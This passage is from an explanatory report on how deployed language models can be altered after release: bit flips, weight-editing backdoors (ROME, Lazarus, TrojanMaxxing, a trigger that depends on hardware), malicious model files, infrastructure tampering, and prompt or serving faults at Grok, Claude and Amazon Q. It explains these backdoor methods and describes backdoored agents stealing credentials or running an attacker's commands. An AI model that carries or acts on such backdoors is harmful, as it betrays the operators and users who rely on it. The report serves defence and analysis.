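| Mount Chimborazo (a real mountain) | 3 | 83% | 62% |
| "Sakiko" as president | 8 | 68% | 33% |
| "Mount Anon" (invented) | 14 | 61% | 36% |

Guo and colleagues describe the side effects of their attack as minor, which seems too generous. With 8-bit weights, the three models they altered scored between 36% and 52% on trivia. In the same comparison, these models scored between 61% and 71% when a different attack flipped 50 bits instead, so the undamaged models presumably did at least about that well. The altered models remained capable but recalled facts less well, and an operator who ran a trivia test before and after the attack might have noticed the drop.

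The search for bits ran on two A100 accelerators, but the physical flips were done on a desktop with a 2012 Intel processor and 8 GB of DDR3 memory. At 16 bits per weight, even the smallest of the three models needs about 16 GB, so the desktop's memory can't have held a whole model in that format. The experiment supports the claim that Rowhammer can flip chosen bits, but it was very different from an attack on a model in service.

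An attacker can also flip bits so that a model misbehaves only under certain conditions. *FlipVLA* (2026) used a limited number of flips to plant backdoors in two models that control robots. When a particular object was present, the robot failed at its task in 90% to 100% of attempts. Without the object, its success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, so ordinary tests would probably miss the change. The paper cites Rowhammer as a reason to take such flips seriously, but its reported results come from altering the models' weights, not from using Rowhammer on a robot's memory. The backdoors also sabotaged the robots' existing tasks rather than giving them new goals.

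Other researchers have weakened models' refusals of harmful requests with a few chosen flips.

On real hardware, the chosen bit must also be in a cell that Rowhammer can flip. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, only about one bit in 75,000 flipped, and a weak cell may flip in only one direction. An attacker can try to influence where the model's data is stored, or look for other bits with a similar effect, but each extra flip needed makes the attack harder. With ECC on, a single flip no longer works, so the attacker would need several flips close together, including the right one. GPUThor's four-bank test produced only one silent error. On current evidence, someone who wants a model to serve a different purpose would do better to use a silent error to take over the machine and then rewrite the weights directly.

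## How can edited files and malicious code change a model?

An attacker who can write to a model's stored file can change any of its weights without using Rowhammer, and the changes come back each time the serving software loads the file. The attacker could break into the operator's storage, or publish an altered copy of a popular model and wait for people to download it. Synacktiv, a security company, outlines the second approach for a model with 7 to 12 billion weights. The attacker edits a few weights and uploads the model to a public model-sharing website. In the company's example, the model writes insecure code whenever a programming request contains the word "Synacktiv". If the airline downloaded a copy like this, then from the first day of service its assistant would differ from the version the developer approved.

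### Files that run code

A model file only needs to hold numbers and labels, but some formats also hold instructions. Much AI software is written in the programming language Python, which can save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved data, and one permitted step is to call a function by name. Loading the file carries out the steps, so a malicious author can add one that runs a command on the computer. The command runs before the model processes any text and has the same permissions as the serving software, which may be enough to copy customer records, rewrite the system prompt or change the weights in memory.

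PyTorch, the most common software library for building language models, saved them in the pickle format for years. Since 2025 it has by default refused to call any function outside a short approved list when loading a file. Nvidia's TensorRT, which stores models already compiled for a particular GPU, has the same problem because its files can include program code. TensorRT runs that code only if the program loading the file has marked it as trusted, so this check gives little protection when a tool marks every file as trusted.

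The safetensors format removes the risk of malicious code running when a model is loaded, because its files contain no instructions. Each file starts with a list of the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the weights themselves. The loader only copies the weights into memory. It has no way to check whether a weight should be 0.015625 or −0.015625, so a valid file can still contain an altered model.

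Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes hidden code from backdoors in a model's weights. Malware scanners are the first defence against hidden code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for them to find. Instead, the model has "effectively learned a conditional instruction" to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input.

Changing an agent's weights can lead to malicious code being run, because the model writes commands that other software executes. Schneier (2026) cites a test by the security company ProjectDiscovery in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented GPU to train a backdoor into a model with 1.5 billion weights and then into one with 7 billion. They connected the larger model to OpenAI's Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model work on a user's code. The model handled ordinary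 requests normally, but when the trigger appeared, it sent the project's credentials to the attacker. The only part of the attack stored in the weights was a web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack months later without altering the model.

Many people deliberately download edited models. According to ProjectDiscovery, the most popular reason is "abliteration", which removes a model's ability to refuse requests by finding the direction in the weights associated with refusal and subtracting it. Someone who wants this change must accept a file that doesn't match the original, and can't easily tell whether its author changed anything else.

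### Changing one fact

ProjectDiscovery retrained its model, but an attacker can also calculate new weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research on hidden behaviour in AI models, says this method generally needs far fewer examples than retraining. It traces the method to Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique for changing a single fact in a model.

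ROME treats part of a language model as a kind of lookup table. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, in which a grid of weights, W, turns one list of numbers into another. When the text mentions a particular person, the block receives a characteristic list, k, and its output, Wk, helps the model recall facts about that person. To find a block that matters, researchers corrupt the words that name the person and measure how the model's answer changes. They then run several sentences about the person through the model to obtain k, and work out an output, v, that would lead to the new answer. In simplified form, the edit is

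$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k \cdot k}$$

and its effect on any input x is

$$W'x = Wx + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot x}{k \cdot k}$$

The fraction is 1 when x equals k, so the block outputs v, and 0 when x has nothing in common with k, so the output doesn't change. An input that overlaps with k by a tenth gets a tenth of the change, so facts about similar people can shift slightly too. The full method reduces this spillover by accounting for the inputs the block usually receives.

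In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company called the edited model PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h". On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

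ROME changes about 67 million weights in GPT-J according to one simple pattern, as the rank-1 adapters that produced emergent misalignment did. Someone who edits a model's file can set a weight to any value and spread the change over many weights, while a bit flip can change a weight to only a handful of values. This helps explain why PoisonGPT had fewer side effects than the models that Guo and colleagues altered with a few bit flips, which became noticeably worse at trivia.

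Editing a false belief about the Moon landing into a model doesn't give it a new goal, but the TrojAI report describes later work that combined similar edits with methods for steering a model's internal activity. This created a backdoor that a concept, such as a topic of conversation, could trigger without an exact phrase.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

*Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026 by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a much smaller edit that affects what an agent does. The method, called Lazarus, uses neurons (single units of a feed-forward block) that output almost nothing on any normal text. An attacker can therefore repurpose these neurons without disturbing the model's existing abilities.

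Each edited neuron stays inactive until a trigger appears, then forces the model to write one particular token. Several neurons activating in turn make the model write a whole command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The trigger can be any ordinary string in the agent's context, such as a date or a company's name.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work through a computer's command line. The agent was asked to repair a web server and worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an external script.

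The table gives the results for the version of Lazarus that refines the edited weights using examples. Each example records an agent's steps, with or without the trigger.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Success when triggered | Average change in normal predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
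| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The command never appeared in the test records without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, as equally vulnerable, although on these figures the attack was clearly less reliable on Qwen. That might still be enough for an attacker, since a command that runs half the time would compromise many machines.

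The last column is a KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's next-token predictions have moved from the original's. It also equals the average rise in loss when the edited model predicts text that the original generated. Loss on ordinary text is often around 2, so a rise of 0.0022 is about 0.1%. A standard test of the model's abilities would be very unlikely to reveal a change this small.

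Under Lazarus, the agent keeps trying to repair the server but at one point types a command that somebody else chose. This doesn't give the model a new goal that it plans for and pursues, but it is still subversion, because a capable agent has served the attacker. The downloaded script could also change the agent's purpose lastingly by rewriting its instructions or replacing its weights.

A defender who has the original weights can find the edit by comparing the two files. Without them, detection is harder but still possible. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors, which flagged 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. That false-positive rate would be a problem when scanning a whole hub. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models would usually find it but would also produce about 97 false alarms.

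### AI agents that edit weights

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. In February 2026, running on Claude Opus 4.5, the agent worked out by itself that an attacker could edit dormant neurons one at a time and chain them together, which is the central idea behind Lazarus.

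*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) turned this kind of work into a general procedure. Agents running on Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models inserted backdoors by editing the weights of models that check images against a content policy, including LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldGemma. As in Lazarus, the edits made the model produce a chosen output one token at a time when the trigger was present. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a moderation model approve a banned image.

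The agents planned their edits rather than relying on trial and error. In every completed session, the agent first ran the target model on a small batch of inputs to measure its internal activity, then planned with almost no further runs before making its first edit. The agents built similar mechanisms in all the models but put them in different places. On QwenGuard, both Opus and Mythos worked mainly in the first layers of the language model, while on ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, Opus chose the last layers. A detector that looked only at the final block, where Lazarus makes its changes, would therefore miss some of these backdoors.

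These agents still needed permission to write to the weights, so they don't make a protected model easier to reach, but they reduce the skill an attacker needs once inside. A few years ago, an edit like this required someone who understood a network's internal workings well, but now a person with the weights file and a capable agent may be able to make it.

### Identical weights, different behaviour

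*Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, shows that the same file might behave differently on different machines, in which case comparing files would not work. Researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, which was using a specially trained version of the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When the model ran on an Apple Mac, Codex opened the Calculator app. When it ran on an Nvidia A100, Codex only replied politely. The weights files on the two machines had the same cryptographic fingerprint, and nothing in the model checked the name of the device.

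The difference came from how the two machines handled extremely small numbers. The formula given earlier for BF16 covers numbers down to 2⁻¹²⁶. Below that, the exponent field is 0, and the seven fraction bits count units of 2⁻¹³³. The number 2⁻¹³⁰ is eight of these units, so doubling it should give sixteen, or 2⁻¹²⁹. CertiK doubled 4,096 such numbers on each machine. The A100 got every answer right, while the Mac returned zero every time.

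Numbers this small normally make no difference to an answer, so CertiK had to train the model to depend on them. The researchers first trained it to request the Calculator tool, then trained a gate, a part of the feed-forward block that controls how strongly a neuron acts, to suppress that request. The gate relied on tiny values that stayed above zero on the A100 but became zero on the Mac, where the request was no longer suppressed and went through. In another experiment, the same method changed whether a model refused a prompt.

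The backdoor is already in the file when the operator receives it, so only the trigger, a move to different hardware, comes from the environment. Suppose the airline tests a downloaded model on rented Nvidia GPUs and then runs it on Macs in its offices. A fingerprint check would confirm that the file is intact, but the assistant would no longer behave as it did in the tests. CertiK advises auditing a model on the machines that will run it.

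Ordinary differences in arithmetic, like those between batches, are mostly harmless, but CertiK's demonstration is evidence that an attacker can use one to trigger a change in a model's behaviour. The demonstration covers only one model and two kinds of machine, and doesn't show how many other combinations would work.

### The machine underneath the model

An attacker who can change the copy of the weights in memory doesn't need to edit the file. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated this with a malicious Python module that used ROME to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory while the model was running. They argue that most security tools would miss the attack because those tools monitor the computer's main processor and not the GPU. Both researchers work for Stealthium, which sells a GPU monitoring product.

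A module like theirs runs within the serving software, which sits on top of several other layers. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with Nvidia, of how a compromised layer could alter a model. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that Eclypsium considers the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, the easiest target. The table explains what the main layers do and why control of each could be enough to alter a model.

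| Layer | Its normal job | How it could alter a model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and kernel (its core) | Runs programs and controls their access to memory | Change the serving software or the data it handles |
| Graphics driver | Passes work and data to the GPU | Change weights on their way to GPU memory, or afterwards |
| Firmware | Starts and controls each device, beneath the operating system | Change what the device loads or does |
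| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control a server remotely | Install altered firmware |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | Handles network traffic on a card with its own processor | Read and rewrite the host's memory |

The demonstration changed the model's answers to two questions. With altered weights, a model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other case, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting medical help (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). According to Eclypsium, such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing.

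Eclypsium also warned of subtler effects beyond these two results. A coding model, for example, might become more likely to choose an unsafe software component or to weaken the check that a website is genuine. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for the underlying problem, an "integrity gap" between the file that the operator verified and the state that produces the answers.

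The attack required a great deal of access. According to CNN's reporting, summarised in Kalaycı's *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (2026), the attacker had to control the server's DPU or BMC, and the relevant security settings had to be off. An attacker who controlled the DPU could then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Nvidia responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. The demonstration assumed those protections were off, so Nvidia's response doesn't contradict it.

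How much this matters in practice depends on how often operators leave them off, which Eclypsium's demonstration can't show. Default settings are not always the safest. Lin, Yan and colleagues found that two cloud providers rented out GPUs without error correction. An attacker could also plausibly take control of a BMC. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote working attacks for nine. A BMC can install firmware updates even when the server is off, so an attacker who controls one may keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled.

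Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result, since its *AI infrastructure* advertises a product that checks these layers. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. There is little reason to doubt the basic claim, because anyone who can write to the memory that holds a model's weights can change the model. The two examples are weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve in practice, because they show changed answers on selected questions but not how reliable the changes were or what else they affected.

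### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers carried out all these attacks on weights, mostly on their own machines. Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT to a public hub, but did so as a demonstration. 송 (2026) reports in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* that nobody had observed real misuse of Lazarus.

eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia software for running AI agents, that let researchers make a lasting change to a model's behaviour without physical access or a stolen password. They used DNS rebinding, in which a malicious web page tricks a visitor's browser into contacting services on the visitor's own network. This gave them access to Ollama, a program that runs models locally. Nvidia has fixed the flaw.

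Malicious code in model files is a real and fairly old problem. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when someone loaded them, though some appeared to be researchers' tests. Such files attack the computer that loads them, and the people who made them don't seem to have been interested in changing what the models do.

Attackers have used model files in real attacks, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a government secretly editing the weights of a deployed model. This is only slightly reassuring, because operators who have never compared their running weights with a trusted copy wouldn't know if there were a backdoor.

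### Poisoned data or direct tampering?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data above direct changes to weights partly because anyone can put text on the public internet and hope that a developer will train on it. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Their example of an attack that has already happened outside the laboratory is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and used it to get around the safety training of the model DeepSeek R1.

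Their other reason is that direct changes are easier to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves obvious zeros in the file. Adding random noise raises the model's loss, which developers can compare with the values they recorded during training. Poisoned data leaves no such trace, because the harmful behaviour is part of what the model learned. In one attack they describe, even a language model with exact knowledge of how the poisoning worked failed to pick out the poisoned examples.

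Banerjee and Aarne's two examples of direct changes are crude, however, and would mainly damage a model. Lazarus zeroes nothing and raises the loss by an amount that a developer could easily overlook. Their argument still holds where a trusted copy is available, since a direct comparison reveals even a tiny edit. It is much weaker when a company downloads a modified model from a hub and has no original to compare it with, or when an attacker changes only the weights in memory.

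They make an exception for model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. For these, they recommend checksums and signed records of each version. They call poisoning public data a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control whether the developer will use the text or what the model will learn from it. A swap avoids this main weakness, and an attacker who swaps or edits a finished model can test the result first.

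Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, because corrupting a model pays less than ransomware or theft. That may be true of a chatbot, but an agent often has access to passwords, files and a command line. ProjectDiscovery's model stole credentials, which criminals already buy and sell. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

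Which threat to prioritise depends on who is defending. A developer of a frontier model has trusted copies, recorded losses and a security team, but nobody can read all of its trillions of words of training data, so poisoned data is probably its bigger problem. The airline doesn't train models and can't inspect the developer's data. It relies on a file, a server and whoever has permission to change them, so tampering after release is the risk it can reduce. The damage would be limited to its own copy of the model, but an attacker could choose that copy because of the bookings and payments it handles.

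## What happens when the software and instructions around a model change?

A deployed system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. New instructions can lead the model to give a different answer, and a fault in the serving software can corrupt the output of a model that is working correctly. Neither change requires access to the memory that holds the weights, and an employee can cause either one by accident.

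Developers often edit system prompts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a review of the 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which found many "hotfixes", short passages Anthropic had added to deal with problems discovered after release. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a more recent example. Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The models had finished training before the suspension, so Anthropic added a paragraph to the prompt telling Claude to confirm it if a user asked. This changed what the model would tell every user without any retraining.

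### Two edits to Grok's prompt

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This affected Grok's answer when people asked who spread the most misinformation on the social network X. VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction.

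xAI reversed the edit once users complained. Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, told X users that the employee had thought the line would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). The wording of the instruction is well established, because outsiders saw it and Babuschkin confirmed it. Only xAI's word supports the rest of the story, including Babuschkin's statement that Musk wasn't involved.

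The next edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, was much cruder. Someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and for several hours the bot answered questions on all sorts of subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had promoted. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply that never mentioned baseball. VentureBeat found the replies coherent and sometimes nuanced, but entirely out of context.

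xAI explained itself late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than 24 hours. It said that the edit was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed code review, the step at which colleagues check a change before release. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It named nobody and gave no technical details.

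Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also suspected the system prompt. According to Platformer's summary, they argued that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, without caring what else the change did, would edit that prompt. Anthropic had once made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the relevant features inside the model and amplifying them, which took far more work. The experts' view supports xAI's account of how the change happened, but not its claim that nobody had authorised it. In its replies, Grok attributed the change to a "rogue employee" and gave a purported copy of the new instruction, but these replies are poor evidence because a chatbot can easily invent an explanation of its own behaviour.

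### Old instructions return

Two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged misidentifying one person it was attacking, then resumed making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

xAI's explanation appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code that ran before the bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, abandoned instructions to the text that Grok received. It stayed active for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. the next day, when xAI took the bot offline. The company said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown. It then deleted the old instructions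 and reorganised the surrounding code.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes. It blamed three passages in particular. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, these amount to telling Grok to write more of it. Grok's replies also became part of the thread, so it could imitate those too.

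This mechanism is plausible, but several facts complicate xAI's account:

- xAI had also changed Grok's public prompt over the preceding weekend. Czopek reports that the new version told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Lawler, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, points out that these lines were separate from the ones xAI blamed.
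- After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, though a similar one appeared in the prompt of its successor, Grok 4, as The Decoder noted. The removal suggests that xAI thought the newer lines might have contributed, or at least didn't want to take the chance.
- xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, in a post quoted by Maginative.
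- Musk had earlier described Grok as too compliant with users. Engadget reports that some of the offensive replies came without any such prompting, and the historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The statements about the model conflict less than they appear to. The model was unchanged, so its weights must already have made these posts possible, but the instructions may have triggered them. A model with different training might only have become ruder when given the same instructions.

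It's harder to tell how much of the behaviour was drift. The weekend's edits were apparently intentional, so they were part of the version xAI had approved, but the old instructions were not. Running the same threads with only the edits, only the old instructions, both, and neither would separate their effects. xAI's statement includes no figures from its own tests, and outsiders could not rerun the bot as it was on 8 July.

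In May, xAI had promised to review edits to the prompt and publish the results, but that offered little protection in July, when the extra text came from a code update. Somebody who read only the public prompt would have missed the extra text, because the published file may not include everything the model receives.

The episode also caused problems after it was fixed. The new Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and got results that included the "MechaHitler" meme. No one had altered Grok 4 to cause this. It was reading about the misbehaviour of an earlier version. xAI changed the prompts again, as Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July.

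### Three faults in the servers that ran Claude

Unlike the instructions in the Grok incidents, faults in serving software usually have no meaning that a model can follow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 without changing its weights or instructions.

One fault made Anthropic's software send some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

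The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose each user sends ten messages and the system misroutes 16% of all messages. If each message were routed independently, about 83% of users would have at least one message misrouted. With perfectly sticky routing, only 16% of users would be affected, but all ten of their messages would be misrouted. Some customers could therefore correctly report that Claude had become much worse while others saw nothing wrong.

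The other two faults affected how the software chose each token. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers running on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fit the text. Some users who asked questions in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August on two versions of Claude Opus and until 2 September on Sonnet 4, when Anthropic undid the change.

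The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Here the software could lose the best token altogether. Claude normally chooses at random among the most probable tokens, after discarding the very unlikely ones. The software keeps the top candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.99, and then rescales what remains:

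$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\text{sum of the probabilities kept}}$$

After the airline's assistant has written "Your ticket", the model might give "is" a probability of 0.95, "isn't" 0.03 and "may" 0.01, treating each word as one token. These add up to 0.99, so the software keeps all three and writes "is" about 96% of the time. If a bug removes "is" from the list after the model has calculated the probabilities correctly, the remaining two add up to 0.04, and the software writes "isn't" 75% of the time. The traveller is then wrongly told that a refundable ticket isn't refundable.

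Anthropic had seen an early sign of this problem in December 2024, when its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token because of a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, which has so few fraction bits that 0.5 and 0.501 become the same number, but the compiler converted some steps to a 32-bit format that keeps them distinct. Different steps could then rank different tokens first, which could cause the most probable token to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

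In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Its errors should have affected only unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault on that model. It also switched to an exact method, which slowed the software less than it once had.

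### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating late that month and deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. In its public notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

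Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. It gave several reasons why these checks didn't reveal the damage. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong token in the middle of an answer. Overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

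Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how noise can hide a fault. If a healthy model gets 80% of questions right, chance would typically move its score on a fresh set of 1,000 questions by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong would lower the expected score by only 0.64 points. A fault that affects 16% of requests but turns only one in ten of the affected correct answers into wrong ones would lower it by 1.3 points, about the same as the noise. A test that sends its questions straight to a healthy server will miss a routing fault of any size, which is one reason Anthropic decided to test its live systems continuously.

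Other engineers were sympathetic, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn. He noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that run one piece of code on an input with a known answer, and thought Anthropic was relying on more evaluations instead. His objection is a good one for token selection, because a program can easily check whether the most probable token is still on the list without judging the quality of the text. But the compiler bug depended on batch size and on which operations ran before and after it, so a simple test of that code alone might have passed. A unit test of the token code also would not have detected the routing bug.

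### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q

The Claude faults were accidental, but in July 2025 an outsider got a destructive request into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public repository. According to a timeline that security researcher Michael Bargury reconstructed from public logs, cited by CyberInsider, a user called lkmanka58 submitted the malicious change on 13 July.

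Amazon's build system held a credential with broader permissions than it needed. An attacker used it to add code to the repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the new code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool with a prompt. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes the prompt as a "cleaning" task that would delete the user's files, along with storage, servers and user accounts in the cloud.

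The code contained a syntax error and never ran. The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", though that motive is as hard to check as the employee's in the Grok case. The request never reached the assistant, so we also don't know whether it would have obeyed. Checking the model's weights or its usual system prompt would not have revealed the tampering, because the extension would have passed the request along as if the user had typed it.

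Amazon's account changed within two days. On 23 July, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) mentioned only an attempted modification, which security researchers had reported, and said it had not affected production services or users. In the 25 July revision, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to customers. By then it had replaced the credential, withdrawn version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, criticised the company for its slow disclosure.

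In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed another weakness in the software around Amazon Q, though not a known attack. If users opened a maliciously prepared project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically, without involving the model.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers used an internal AI tool in a far more damaging attack in 2026, but it isn't clear that anyone altered the tool. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the sequence of events from Binance's report. In September, a software engineer looking for a new job downloaded a malicious "assignment" from a fake employer. On 20 October, the attackers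 used that engineer's computer and the AI tool to take control of the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used one of those computers and stolen credentials to start the theft.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. The phrase could mean at least two things. The attackers may have changed the tool's code or instructions, which would be a loss of integrity. Or they may have logged in as the engineer and given commands to a tool that still worked as Binance intended, in which case the fault lay in who could use the tool and what it could reach.

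Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls. This doesn't show whether the attackers altered the tool, since a company would sensibly rebuild a tool that attackers had used, whether or not they had changed it. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the use of the victim's own AI was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no model. Segal also said the attackers "used" the tool, which leaves open whether they altered it.

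### Which changes redirected a system?

| Incident | What changed | How long | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One line of the system prompt | Briefly | Redirected on one topic |
| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | Several hours | Redirected, and worse at answering |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | 16 hours | Redirected |
| Claude, routing | Which servers handled requests | 30 days to the first fix | Weaker |
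| Claude, TPU configuration | Probabilities of tokens | Up to 8 days | Weaker, with some stray words |
| Claude, compiler | Choice of token | About 10 days on Haiku 3.5 | Weaker |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Code carrying a destructive request | One released version | None, but meant to redirect |
| Binance, October 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Served the attackers, perhaps unaltered |

The changes that redirected a working model all gave it new instructions. An instruction describes a purpose in words, and training has made the model good at carrying out such purposes, so someone editing the instructions doesn't need to understand the weights or search for the right bits to change. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

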